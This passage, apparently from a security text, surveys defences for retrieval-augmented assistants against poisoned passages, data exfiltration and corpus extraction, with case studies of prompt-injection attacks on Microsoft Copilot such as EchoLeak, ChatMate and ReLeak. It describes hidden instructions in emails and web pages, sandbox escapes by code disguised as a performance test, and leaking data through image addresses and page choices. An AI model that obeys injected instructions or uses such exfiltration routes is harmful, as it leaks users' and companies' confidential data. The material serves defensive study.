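A 1,000-token document contains at most 100,000 unbroken extracts of up to 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, someone who can write freely can choose from $10^{500}$ inputs of 100 tokens.

The argument depends only on the number of possible outputs, so it doesn't rule out harmful ones. A handbook might contain the sentence "Staff abroad may claim a hotel upgrade only if the finance director approves." The first seven words are an exact extract and long enough to pass, but on their own they suggest that no approval is needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise a similar concern about a chatbot for medicine leaflets, where a user could persuade the model to leave out the warnings. Requiring whole sentences would prevent the misleading handbook extract, but the chatbot could still omit warnings.

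In ordinary use with GPT-4.1 mini, the most accurate version was correct on 95% of questions about invented documents, compared with 94% for a standard system, and on 89% of biomedical questions, compared with 86%. But it took 8.66 seconds per question instead of 0.78. It also declined to answer only 1% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer, while the standard system declined 24%. The summariser isn't given the question, so it can't detect when the extracts fail to answer it. For the same reason, the system can't add up figures from two passages when the user wants a total.

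### A false document still gives a false summary

*Highlight & Summarize* assumes honest documents, so it offers no protection against Eve's sales report. The dual-model designs assume hostile documents, but they mainly protect actions and the movement of data. If Bob asks for a summary of jacket sales, the quarantined model reads Alice's report and Eve's together. Eve's line about precedence can work on that model as it did on Copilot, in which case Bob gets her false figures. Every check still passes, because the system has called no forbidden tool and sent nothing without permission.

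Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. A stricter policy could stop the agent from sending such a summary to other people, but by default FIDES doesn't check what the agent shows its own user.

Labels can at least tell Bob who may have influenced the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which the trust part of a label is the set of possible writers. Combining two texts then joins the sets:

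$$\{\text{Alice}\}\cup\{\text{Eve}\}=\{\text{Alice},\text{Eve}\}.$$

The software could print both names beside the summary, as it does with citations. It could also refuse to update the sales forecast from any text that Eve may have written.

Map-reduce would help more with the summary. If a separate model extracted the revenue figure from each report, Eve's line would not affect how the system read Alice's report. Bob would then see two conflicting figures, as he did in Eve's first, unsuccessful attempt. If he wants a single figure, the system needs to combine the reports by a rule that one dishonest author can't control.

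## Limiting the effect of false passages on answers

Eve's report can still mislead Bob if she deletes the line about precedence and leaves only her false revenue figures. It would then contain no instruction for a model to resist and no request for an action that code could block.

An important answer should not depend on a single source unless the operator has given that source authority over the subject. For example, a system may rely on the finance handbook alone for the Norwegian travel allowance, but not on a wiki page that anyone can edit. Most systems don't follow this principle, because they paste all the retrieved passages into one context and leave the model to resolve any disagreement.

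### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question once for each retrieved passage, seeing only that passage. The model replies "I don't know" if it finds nothing relevant. A program discards those replies and combines the rest.

Combining answers is easy for multiple-choice questions, where the program counts votes. Open questions are harder because two answers can have the same meaning but different wording, so RobustRAG has two other methods for them.

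The keyword method extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. If *n* passages gave an answer, the program keeps the keywords that appear in at least

$$\mu=\min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

answers, where α and β are settings. The model then answers the question again from these keywords alone, without the passages.

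For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers to be kept, so a false word from a single bad passage is removed. But if five or fewer passages yield an answer, μ is at most 1, so one appearance is enough and the false word reaches the final step, where the model has to choose between it and the true one.

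The decoding method combines the passages as the model writes each token. It adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate token under each passage, then picks the token with the highest total. A bad passage can add at most 1 to any total, because no probability exceeds 1. The method needs the probabilities at every step, which makes it impractical with many commercial models.

### How large a lead guarantees the answer

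Suppose that *k* is the number of retrieved passages and the attacker controls *k′* of them. If the attacker adds new passages, they push the *k′* lowest-ranked honest ones out of the results. Let *a* be the votes for the leading answer among the honest passages that remain, and *b* the votes for the runner-up. At worst, every bad passage votes for the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

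$$a>b+k',\qquad\text{or}\qquad a-b>k'.$$

An attacker who can edit existing passages is more dangerous, since each edit can take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up. If *A* and *B* are the votes among all *k* original passages, the condition becomes

$$A-k'>B+k',\qquad\text{or}\qquad A-B>2k'.$$

Take ten passages about the Norwegian allowance. Six give the correct 700 kroner, two give an outdated 650, and the two lowest-ranked don't mention Norway. An attacker wants the system to answer 650:

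| Attack | Votes for 700 | Votes for 650 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 700 |
| Two passages added | 6 | 4 | 700 |
| Two passages replaced | 4 | 4 | Tie |

Adding passages does less harm here because the two passages it displaces did not count in the vote. If it had displaced two of the passages that gave 700, the vote would also have been tied.

When the honest passages all agree, both conditions reduce to *k′* < *k*/2, so the vote can withstand up to four bad passages out of ten. If some honest passages are outdated or mistaken, the attacker needs fewer bad passages to change the answer.

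Software can also check the condition for replaced passages while the system is running. An operator sees the votes only after any attack has happened, but if the leading answer is at least three votes ahead, no change to a single passage could make another answer win. This doesn't show that the answer is true.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of test questions on which the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes in the malicious passages. They used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each question and allowed the attacker one malicious passage. Across three models, certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current events, and 31–38% on the open-ended version, which used the keyword method. The results for Mistral 7B, one of the three models, also show the difference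 between adding and replacing passages.

| Questions | Correct with no attack | Guaranteed with one passage added | Guaranteed with one passage replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| Natural Questions, open | 61% | 26% | 20% |

The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy that holds even if the attacker knows the defence in full. In a test with an injection planted in one passage, the defended system answered 72% of the open RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 5% for an undefended one. A better attack could reduce the defended system's accuracy on those questions, but not below 38%.

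These results come from 2024 tests of models that are now old. Each dataset supplied only 100 questions, so a figure such as 38% could be off by about ten percentage points. Computing the certificate requires the correct answer and a clean set of passages, so it describes performance on a benchmark, and an operator can't use it to check whether an answer is safe when the system is in use.

The loss of usefulness varied by model and task. On open RealtimeQA questions with no attack, Mistral scored 71% with the keyword method and 69% without a defence, while GPT-3.5 fell from 65% to 56%. Long answers lost more quality, because a list of keywords leaves out much of what the passages said. When another language model graded biographies out of 100, Mistral's score dropped from 78 to 65. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to generate. RobustRAG in this form also can't combine a fact from one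 passage with a fact from another, so it can't add up two regions' sales for Bob.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

A system can avoid much of the damage to long answers by using the separate answers only to choose which documents the model reads. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the program chooses the one with higher-ranked documents.

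This set contains exactly the honest documents if the classifier is perfect, the honest documents all agree, and fewer than half of the documents are bad. In a simulation where the classifier wrongly reported 5% of honest pairs as contradictions and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, the defence still worked when up to about three in ten documents were bad.

GPT-4o mini scored 81 on biographies with no defence, 80 with ReliabilityRAG and 61 with RobustRAG's keyword method. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, an injection in the top-ranked document cut accuracy from 67% to 31% with no defence and from 66% to 60% with ReliabilityRAG. ReliabilityRAG added less than half a second per question in timing tests with ten documents and two small models.

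For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples of documents, favouring the higher-ranked ones, and compares the answers from each sample. Its protection then depends heavily on the malicious document's rank. In a test with 50 documents, the malicious one reached the final selection for 61% of questions when it ranked first and for 0.8% when it ranked last.

Shen and colleagues justify relying on rank by pointing out that web search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation of their results. But in their experiments they reordered Google's results with a reranker, which judges relevance, so this argument doesn't apply to the order they tested. A company's internal search also usually ranks passages by similarity to the query, and PoisonedRAG showed that an attacker can write passages that rank well on similarity. Relying on rank without a separate measure of reliability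 would therefore give extra influence to the attacker who is best at matching queries.

The researchers also tried an attack on the contradiction check. A planted passage contained an instruction to answer "A or B", where A was the true answer and B the false one, because the classifier rarely detects a conflict between "A or B" and "A". When the planted passage ranked first, the attack raised its selection rate from 61% to 72%, but accuracy didn't fall because the final model usually chose A. Shen and colleagues describe a more worrying attack that they didn't test, in which a document leads the model to give an innocent answer when read alone and a malicious one when read with other documents. RobustRAG with one passage per group is safe from this attack because its passages never share a context.

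### Weighting sources by their record

Both methods start by treating passages as equals, apart from their rank. RA-RAG, by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead gives each source a weight based on its past answers. Before the system goes into use, it answers a set of factual questions from each source separately. It takes a vote on each question and computes $w_i$, the share of source *i*'s answers that agree with the winner. For *N* sources, the new weight is

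$$v_i=Nw_i-1.$$

The system repeats the vote with these weights until they settle, without human fact-checking. When a user asks a question, it consults the few most reliable sources with relevant information and chooses the answer with the greatest total weight.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG, which estimates how reliable each source is, on nine simulated sources. Between one and seven of them gave true information only 10% of the time, and the rest did so 90% of the time. Plain voting performed much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG still performed well. On real statements, RA-RAG estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, compared with 0.165 according to fact-checkers, and a breaking-news account's at 0.660, compared with 0.738.

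These weights are based only on agreement between sources, so if most sources repeated the same false answers, cross-checking would rate them as reliable and the honest sources as unreliable. The main experiments didn't include an attacker who tries to manipulate the ratings, for example by being accurate on everything except the one fact they want to falsify. Eve could do this easily, since nearly all her other reports may be correct.

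High weights can also defeat the purpose of voting by letting one source outvote others. With nine sources, one rated 0.9 has a weight of 7.1, slightly more than the combined weight of two sources rated 0.5. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable source may suddenly spread false information after someone hacks its account. A cap on each weight would limit the damage, but it would also give less reliable sources more influence in ordinary use.

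Cross-checking also requires several sources that cover the same facts. That is realistic for news, but Hwang and colleagues concede that it is difficult for specialised topics, and much of a company's internal information appears in only one or two places. For such information, a designer would do better to use the trust levels that an admission gate assigns by subject.

### Looking for unusual groups

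Some defences compare the passages instead of the answers generated from them. Xu and colleagues describe TrustRAG and GRADA as methods for finding passages with weak support. TrustRAG clusters similar passages, and GRADA connects related ones in a graph. This TrustRAG is different from the work of the same name that covers VeriRAG.

*GuardRAG* (2026) uses clustering to detect signs of coordination among passages. It retrieves extra passages, removes duplicates, groups the rest by meaning and drops clusters that look suspicious. It makes no additional calls to a language model, and it reduced the success of several kinds of poisoning in tests with six models. However, a few bad passages may not form a recognisable pattern, and legitimate passages that closely agree may look coordinated.

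Voting counts agreement among passages as evidence for a claim, whereas GuardRAG can count it as grounds for suspicion. Pages from three departments that quote the same handbook may have text that looks like that of three planted pages repeating the same lie. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the pages and whether the writers worked independently.

### Blocking attention between documents

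Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, leave all the passages in one context but change how the model processes them. Language models use attention to build each token's representation from earlier tokens, so if Eve's report comes before Alice's figures, the model's representation of those figures depends on Eve's text. Their method, SDAG, blocks attention between tokens in different documents. The question, placed after the documents, and the answer can still draw on all of them.

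The researchers tested SDAG on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. SDAG substantially reduced the attack success rate. When the retrieved passages included one false document, it outperformed the two published defences they compared it with. When there were several, it worked best combined with those defences.

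In the main single-document test, the false passage came last, so the honest passages could not have attended to it even without SDAG. The improvement suggests that a false passage becomes more persuasive when it can attend to the honest ones.

SDAG requires control over the model's attention, so it can't be used with most rented models. It initially lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but a short period of further training restored it. Because the answer still draws on every document, SDAG reduces a false passage's influence but sets no upper limit on it.

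### When the honest passages are not a majority

Xu and colleagues point out that defences which combine passages often assume that bad passages are a limited minority, while filters assume that they look unusual. Ordinary search results can break the first assumption even before an attack. Shen and colleagues found that, on average, only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, or about two or three documents in ten. Irrelevant documents should produce an "I don't know" and be excluded, so three false documents that support the same answer could be enough to determine the final answer.

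For their tests with several malicious documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant documents with rephrased copies of relevant ones. With four of ten documents malicious, accuracy on RealtimeQA was about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. Without this change to the corpus, the four malicious documents would often have outnumbered the relevant ones.

An attacker can also supply the majority of the passages. If Eve writes five reports, a system that counts passages gives her five votes. The system should instead count each author once, using the source in the provenance record. Bob's planning memo shouldn't get a separate vote, because its figures came from Eve. Neither rule helps if Eve persuades colleagues to repeat her figures or controls several accounts.

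False documents that support one another can defeat even a system designed to audit them. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) uses separate AI agents to extract claims from each document and to audit those claims before anything reaches the answer. When its designers planted several such documents, the attack got past the audit 70.3% of the time. An auditor that can only compare documents has little basis for rejecting false ones that corroborate each other. The 70.3% figure applies to this system and this attack, and the paper calls for larger tests.

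*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) describes a subtler kind of collusion, in which an attacker spreads a false claim over several documents that each look harmless. The claim influences the answer only when the system retrieves those documents together. Answering from each passage separately should weaken this attack, because no single passage fully supports the claim. ReliabilityRAG may be more exposed, since it puts documents that pass its contradiction check into the same context.

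Sometimes only one source is correct. The finance handbook may be the only page with the new allowance of 750 kroner, while a dozen old emails and travel reports still mention 700. A vote among these sources gives the wrong answer even though nobody has lied. The system should use the source with authority over the subject and rely on voting only where no such source exists.

Bad passages can also look normal, as the fluent planted documents in *SilentRetrieval* did. Dekel and colleagues found that false documents were more effective when their embeddings were closer to those of the honest documents. An attacker who writes in the style of the corpus is therefore both harder to detect and more persuasive.

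### When to show a conflict or decline to answer

For Bob's question about jacket sales, the system has one report from Alice and one from Eve, so a vote cannot decide between them. ReliabilityRAG would keep the higher-ranked report and drop the other without telling Bob. That is worse than Eve's first attempt, when Copilot showed him both versions. Shen and colleagues suggest that future versions of ReliabilityRAG could summarise each view or ask the user to clarify the question.

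A designer could use rules like these, counting each independent author once:

| What the system finds | Response |
|---|---|
| An answer from a source with authority over the subject | Give that answer and note any disagreement underneath |
| No such source, but one answer leads by at least three votes | Give the answer with its sources |
| No such source, and a smaller lead or a tie | Show the competing answers with authors and dates |
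| Only one source, without authority | Attribute the claim to its author |
| A conflict that affects a payment or another consequential action | Stop and ask a responsible person |

Declining to answer prevents errors but can make an assistant nearly useless. Cordon-MAS answered only 40–79% of ordinary questions, depending on the dataset, and did worst on questions that require facts from several documents. The Cordon-MAS paper defends the refusals by noting that a standard system gave wrong answers without any warning 47% of the time. Refusing this often is reasonable for questions about drug doses, but employees who get no answer to half their questions about travel expenses will probably ask a colleague instead.

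A system that refuses to answer whenever its sources disagree is also open to attack, because Eve can block an answer by planting one page that contradicts it. An unapproved page should therefore never suppress an answer from an authoritative source. The page could still appear in the note underneath, because the wiki editor may be the first to notice that the handbook is out of date.

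## Blocking the routes by which data leaves

A hidden instruction can also make an assistant collect confidential text for an outsider. Comparing retrieved passages doesn't prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need to change the answer the user gets. The theft succeeds only if the text reaches a place the outsider can read, so a designer can prevent it by closing the outbound channels.

### Three ingredients of a theft

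*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Suppose a stranger emails Bob an instruction to find the company's supplier contracts and send them to a certain address. An assistant that reads Bob's mail, searches the company's files and sends messages has all three capabilities, so it could carry out the instruction.

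Removing any one of three capabilities stops this attack, even if the model doesn't recognise it and follows every instruction it reads. If the assistant can't read mail from strangers, it never receives the attacker's instruction. If it can't read company files, it can't find the contracts. If it can't send anything out, the contracts stay inside the company.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. Because the third property includes changing state, the rule covers damage as well as data theft, for example when an injection makes the agent delete files. An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions.

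Whichever element the designer removes, Bob loses something:

| Element removed | How | What Bob loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers |
| Private data | The assistant uses a browser with no company login | Answers from the company's own files |
| Outbound channel | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or Bob approves each message | Messages to new contacts while Bob is away |

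Removing the outbound channel is the only option for most company assistants. They have little purpose without the company's files, and untrusted content is hard to keep out because a trusted colleague may forward a stranger's email. Meta suggests filtering an agent's data by author, which would need provenance records like those an admission gate uses.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, so it would not have stopped Eve's false sales report. The rule applies to one session at a time. Meta lets an agent browse the web first and then open internal systems, as long as it loses the ability to communicate at that point. Communication has to stay off until a new session starts, because the text of the web pages is still in the context.

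A rule that applies to one session at a time can fail when an assistant stores notes. The assistant may save an instruction from a web page in one session and read it in a later session that seems to contain no untrusted input. Notes therefore have to keep the trust level of their sources, like any other text the model writes.

### The routes and their controls

An image in an answer can leak data without Bob clicking anything, because his browser automatically requests the image from an address in the answer. That address can contain any text, so an injected instruction can make the model add the directors' travel allowance to it. The server's owner then finds the figure in the server's log, even if the image doesn't exist.

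A designer needs a control for each route, and attackers have ways round all of them:

| Route | Control | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | Load no images automatically, or only from listed domains | A listed domain forwards the request |
| Link in an answer | Remove links to unlisted domains | A listed site redirects the browser |
| Saved file | Remove outside addresses from files the model creates | The filter misses an address deep in the file |
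| Code sandbox | Block all network traffic | A flaw lets the code escape |
| Web search and browsing | Open only addresses that a trusted source returned | The choice of address carries the data |
| Email and other tool calls | List permitted recipients, or ask the user to confirm | Outsiders can read the permitted destination, or the user approves without looking |

Lists of permitted domains can fail because a large domain may also fetch images from other sites. Suppose the list includes a search engine that makes previews of images from across the web. The browser requests a preview of an image at the attacker's address, which contains the stolen text. The browser contacts only the permitted domain, but the search engine then contacts the attacker. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery, and the search engine is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

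A permitted site can redirect a program to an address that is not on the list of permitted sites, and a program that checks only the first address will not detect this. The control should check every address in the chain of redirects, and the list should exclude services that fetch any address on request.

A saved file can leak data later, when a program opens it and fetches outside content. Office documents can refer to outside images, and servers often open new files in the background to index them or make previews. A filter in the chat window doesn't cover those servers, so they need their own network block.

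A code sandbox is an isolated environment where the assistant runs programs it has written, for example to draw a chart. The code must not be able to change the sandbox's limits. The security company Sophos describes a tool called nono that makes the operating system's core enforce a list of permitted actions, which the model can't override.

Browsing is harder to control because reading a page means sending a request. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration against Google's programming tool Antigravity, in which a web page with a hidden instruction made the agent collect passwords and code and then carry them out by opening a malicious site. Meta's remedy is to refuse addresses that the agent has constructed itself. That stops the agent from adding text to an address, but if an agent makes *m* requests and can choose among *n* addresses each time, its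 choices can still carry up to

$$m\log_2 n\ \text{bits}.$$

For example, an attacker's site could offer ten ordinary pages numbered 0 to 9. An agent that opens pages 1, 6, 0 and 0 reveals the directors' allowance of 1,600 kroner, about 13 bits, in four requests. A long contract would take thousands of requests, so a limit on requests per site helps. If the agent instead read stored copies of pages from a search provider, the site's owner would see no requests and the leak would stop, but the agent would miss recent changes.

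The designer has to check who can read the destination of each tool call. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public issues, read private code and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. An attacker could plant an instruction in a public issue and collect the private data from a pull request. A list of permitted domains would not block this theft, because the data would never leave GitHub.

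### Five attacks on Copilot products

Security companies published five such attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants between June 2025 and December 2026. These companies have a reason to stress the danger because they sell protection, but all five attacks are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Microsoft has published its own records for several of them.

EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, started with an email from an outsider. The victim didn't have to open it, because Copilot retrieved it while answering an ordinary question. According to the 2025 paper on the attack, the instruction hidden in the email got past Microsoft's injection detector and a filter for outside links. The browser loaded images only from listed domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that forwarded the request. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot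 Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's entry, lists the severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. A forum post, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, dates the fix to May 2025. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that the security company Varonis disclosed in June 2026, required the user to click one crafted link. The link opened Copilot's search with the attacker's instruction already in it. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that the attack exposed emails, calendar events and stored files. Copilot cleaned its output before the final display, but the browser could request an image before the cleaning took effect. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing,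 which passed it on to the attacker.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) describes SearchLeak as fully mitigated and not exploited. It rates the flaw "Critical" but scores it only 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives the flaw 10 out of 10, which doesn't match Microsoft's score.

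*Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026), written for the security company Rubrik, describes an attack that went through Copilot's code sandbox. When a user asked about a malicious document, the document made Copilot run the attacker's code. Copilot screened code by its apparent purpose and refused code that openly examined its surroundings, so the researchers disguised theirs as a performance test. The code then escaped from the sandbox to the machine that hosted it.

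The attacker could now question the victim's Copilot, read the full answers and decide what to ask next, without any further action by the victim. Microsoft lists the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, with a score of 8.8. It is unclear when Microsoft closed this path or whether anyone had used it.

CoSnitch affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product, but not the version for companies, according to Breached.Company (2026). Varonis found it by asking Copilot why it refused certain requests and using each explanation to plan the next attempt. Clicking a crafted link ran the attacker's instruction immediately, without confirmation. The security vendor Hexnode explains that the data left through Copilot's own web-fetching tool. If the victim had connected Gmail or Google Drive, the attacker could reach those too.

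In another part of CoSnitch, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the instructions remained after the user changed their password. Users should therefore check what their assistant has stored, as Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* recommends. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, but Microsoft didn't fix them until 18 August 2026. Microsoft lists CoSnitch as an information disclosure that requires no action by customers, and Varonis found no evidence of abuse.

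### ReLeak

The company behind EchoLeak, Aim Security, became part of Cato Networks in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 the same team published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel. Each started with an email that the victim didn't have to open, and Microsoft's protections against injection blocked none of them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the three routes:

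- **Images:** Copilot put confidential text in the address of an image. The browser loaded the image through Bing, which contacted the attacker's server.
- **Saved files:** Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing an outside link with the data in it. Microsoft's servers contacted the link while processing the file.
- **Code:** A program in Copilot's sandbox got past the network block and sent the data directly.

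Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that, in Cato's tests, data left through the file route one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Checking only the chat would have missed this leak. Antipov also notes that Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the code sandbox has no network traffic in either direction.

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed them on its own servers, closing the code route on 17 September, the file route on 11 November and the image route on 15 November. Cato knows of no victims. Microsoft rated the code flaw "Critical", with a score of 8.6. Two of the three catalogue entries were still empty when Cato published, so most of the public detail comes from Cato.

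| Attack | Way in | Control that failed | Fixed | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email, no click | List of image domains | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| SearchLeak | Link, one click | Cleaning of output, trust in Bing | By 4 June 2026 | None, according to Microsoft |
| ChatMate | Document | Code filter and sandbox | Unclear | Unclear |
| CoSnitch | Link, one click | Confirmation, limits on page fetching | 18 August 2026 | None, according to Varonis |
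| ReLeak | Email, no click | Trust in Bing, file processing, sandbox | September to November 2026 | None, according to Cato |

Microsoft's statements about exploitation are stronger evidence than a security company's, because Microsoft runs the servers. A victim's company could easily miss such a theft, since a request to Bing looks like ordinary traffic.

### Why the attacks kept coming back

The fixes closed particular routes but left the cause in place. Microsoft described SearchLeak as fully mitigated in June 2026, yet ReLeak sent data out through Bing again, this time without the user clicking anything. ChatMate escaped from the code sandbox, and ReLeak got past the sandbox's network block. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes another bypass, in a related Microsoft product, in which a malicious add-on took commands from an attacker's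 server and could send back mail, files and chats.

Faisal quotes the ReLeak researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the return of the Bing route supports it. Willison lists similar attacks since 2023 on products from companies besides Microsoft, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Slack, and writes that vendors usually responded by closing the outbound route.

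These cases can't show whether Copilot is becoming safer overall, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody outside Microsoft knows how many attempts fail. The list is also incomplete: Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026) covers three other information disclosure flaws that Microsoft published on 7 May 2026. Copilot also gained new functions over this period, and each could become a new route for data to leave.

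Nobody knows how to make a language model reliably separate instructions from data, so Microsoft could hardly have removed the cause of these attacks. Closing the routes by which data leaves is therefore the right kind of defence, but Microsoft closed several of them only after researchers had found a way to get data out. Waiting for such reports is becoming riskier because Cato used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, and a criminal could do the same.

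A safer design starts by blocking every outside address for each component that handles the model's output, including the browser, the code sandbox and the servers that process saved files. The operator then opens only the routes that a task needs, and information flow control can close them again once private data and untrusted text are in the same context. Users would lose outside images in answers and live web content in generated documents, which most office work can do without. Before adding a feature, developers should list every server that will handle its output and check whether that server can contact an address the model wrote.

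## Leaks through permitted answers and stored vectors

Even if an assistant has no outbound channels, a series of permitted answers can reveal more to its user than the operator intended. For example, a pharmacist could copy a whole drug database through permitted searches. Stored embeddings can also leak information, because someone who obtains them can often reconstruct the original text without querying the assistant.

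### Copied text, recovered facts and membership

An answer can repeat the source's wording, which matters most to a publisher who sells that wording. It can also reveal a fact in different words. For example, the answer "1,600 kroner a day" repeats very little of the board file but still reveals the directors' allowance.

A user may also want to learn whether a particular document is in the corpus. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval, lists this attack as membership inference. In general, the attacker already knows part of the document and asks about details that few other sources would contain. Correct, specific answers suggest that the document is in the corpus. If the corpus belongs to an HIV clinic, finding a person's referral letter there reveals that the person is probably a patient, even to an attacker who has already read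 the letter.

Private details can also leak without an attacker. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), someone asks a medical assistant about the side effects of radiation therapy, and the answer includes details of an identifiable patient.

### Copying a corpus one question at a time

According to *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an extraction query must retrieve sensitive text and get the model to reproduce it without triggering the system's defences. Early attacks openly asked the model to repeat its context. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 250 such prompts in *The Good and The Bad* to extract 89 passages about chosen diseases from a collection of medical dialogues. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), which cites similar findings by Qi and colleagues, automated the attack with a freely available language model.

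Later attacks use ordinary questions and piece the corpus together from the answers. *Connect the Dots* compares three attacks, each with 1,000 queries against collections of 1,000 documents:

| Attack | How it chooses the next question | Average share of documents reached |
|---|---|---|
| RAGThief | Continues from the last answer | 9.6% |
| IKEA | Uses keywords from earlier answers | 46.1% |
| RAGCrawler | Looks for gaps in a map of what it has learned | 66.8% |

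RAGThief openly requests the text, and it got nothing from GPT-4o-mini, which has built-in safeguards. IKEA's questions look harmless but tend to return to the same topics. RAGCrawler records the things mentioned in each answer and how they are related. If it has recorded the fixes for two software faults but not for a third, it asks about the third.

A document counts as "reached" if the search retrieved it, even if the attacker learned little from it. The researchers also built a substitute assistant from the answers RAGCrawler collected. It answered 38–53% of test questions, so it is a poor replacement for the original, but the theft is still substantial.

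Some systems rewrite users' queries to remove unsafe instructions, but this made the RAGThief attack more effective. With a Llama model answering, rewriting raised the attack's average reach from 15% to 58%. It may have turned clumsy attack prompts into good search queries.

A query budget limits how many questions a user may ask. If a user has *B* queries, each retrieves *k* passages and the corpus holds *N*, then

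$$\text{share of the corpus reached}\;\le\;\frac{Bk}{N}.$$

A user limited to 1,000 queries, each returning ten passages, can retrieve at most 1% of a collection of a million passages. The same limit does not protect a collection of 1,000 passages, because 100 well-chosen queries could retrieve all of it. An operator could instead count the different passages each user has retrieved, which would distinguish a pharmacist who keeps checking the same fifty drugs from one who is working through the catalogue. Accounts that belong to one customer should share a limit, or the customer can split the queries among them.

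### A guard that stops copying but not fact recovery

A query budget that protects a large corpus from wholesale copying may still allow enough questions to uncover a single secret. For *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu and colleagues built a testbed with 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions.

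The defence was an 8-gram guard, which removes from an answer any run of eight words that matches a protected source. It first normalises the text, for example by undoing inserted separators. Without normalisation, the guard missed at least 96% of the copies made by an attack that inserted separators.

The attacker was a program that chose each query after seeing the previous answer, including any refusals and deletions. With the model Qwen3-8B, it achieved the following:

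| Defence | Queries | Documents with 20 tokens copied in a row | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| 8-gram guard | 1 | 0% | 3.3% |
| 8-gram guard | 2 | 0% | 5.0% |
| 8-gram guard | 3 | 0% | 48.3% |

A test with one or two queries would have made the guard look effective at protecting facts. But a limit of two queries wouldn't be safe, because another attacker might ask the most revealing question first.

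These figures come from only 40 documents, and the 95% confidence intervals for 60.0% and 48.3% overlap, so it is unclear whether the guard reduced fact recovery. The 48.3% may also overstate the leak, because the model may have learned some of the Wikipedia facts in training. The attacker recovered 63% of the facts from Wikipedia but only 24% of those from scientific papers.

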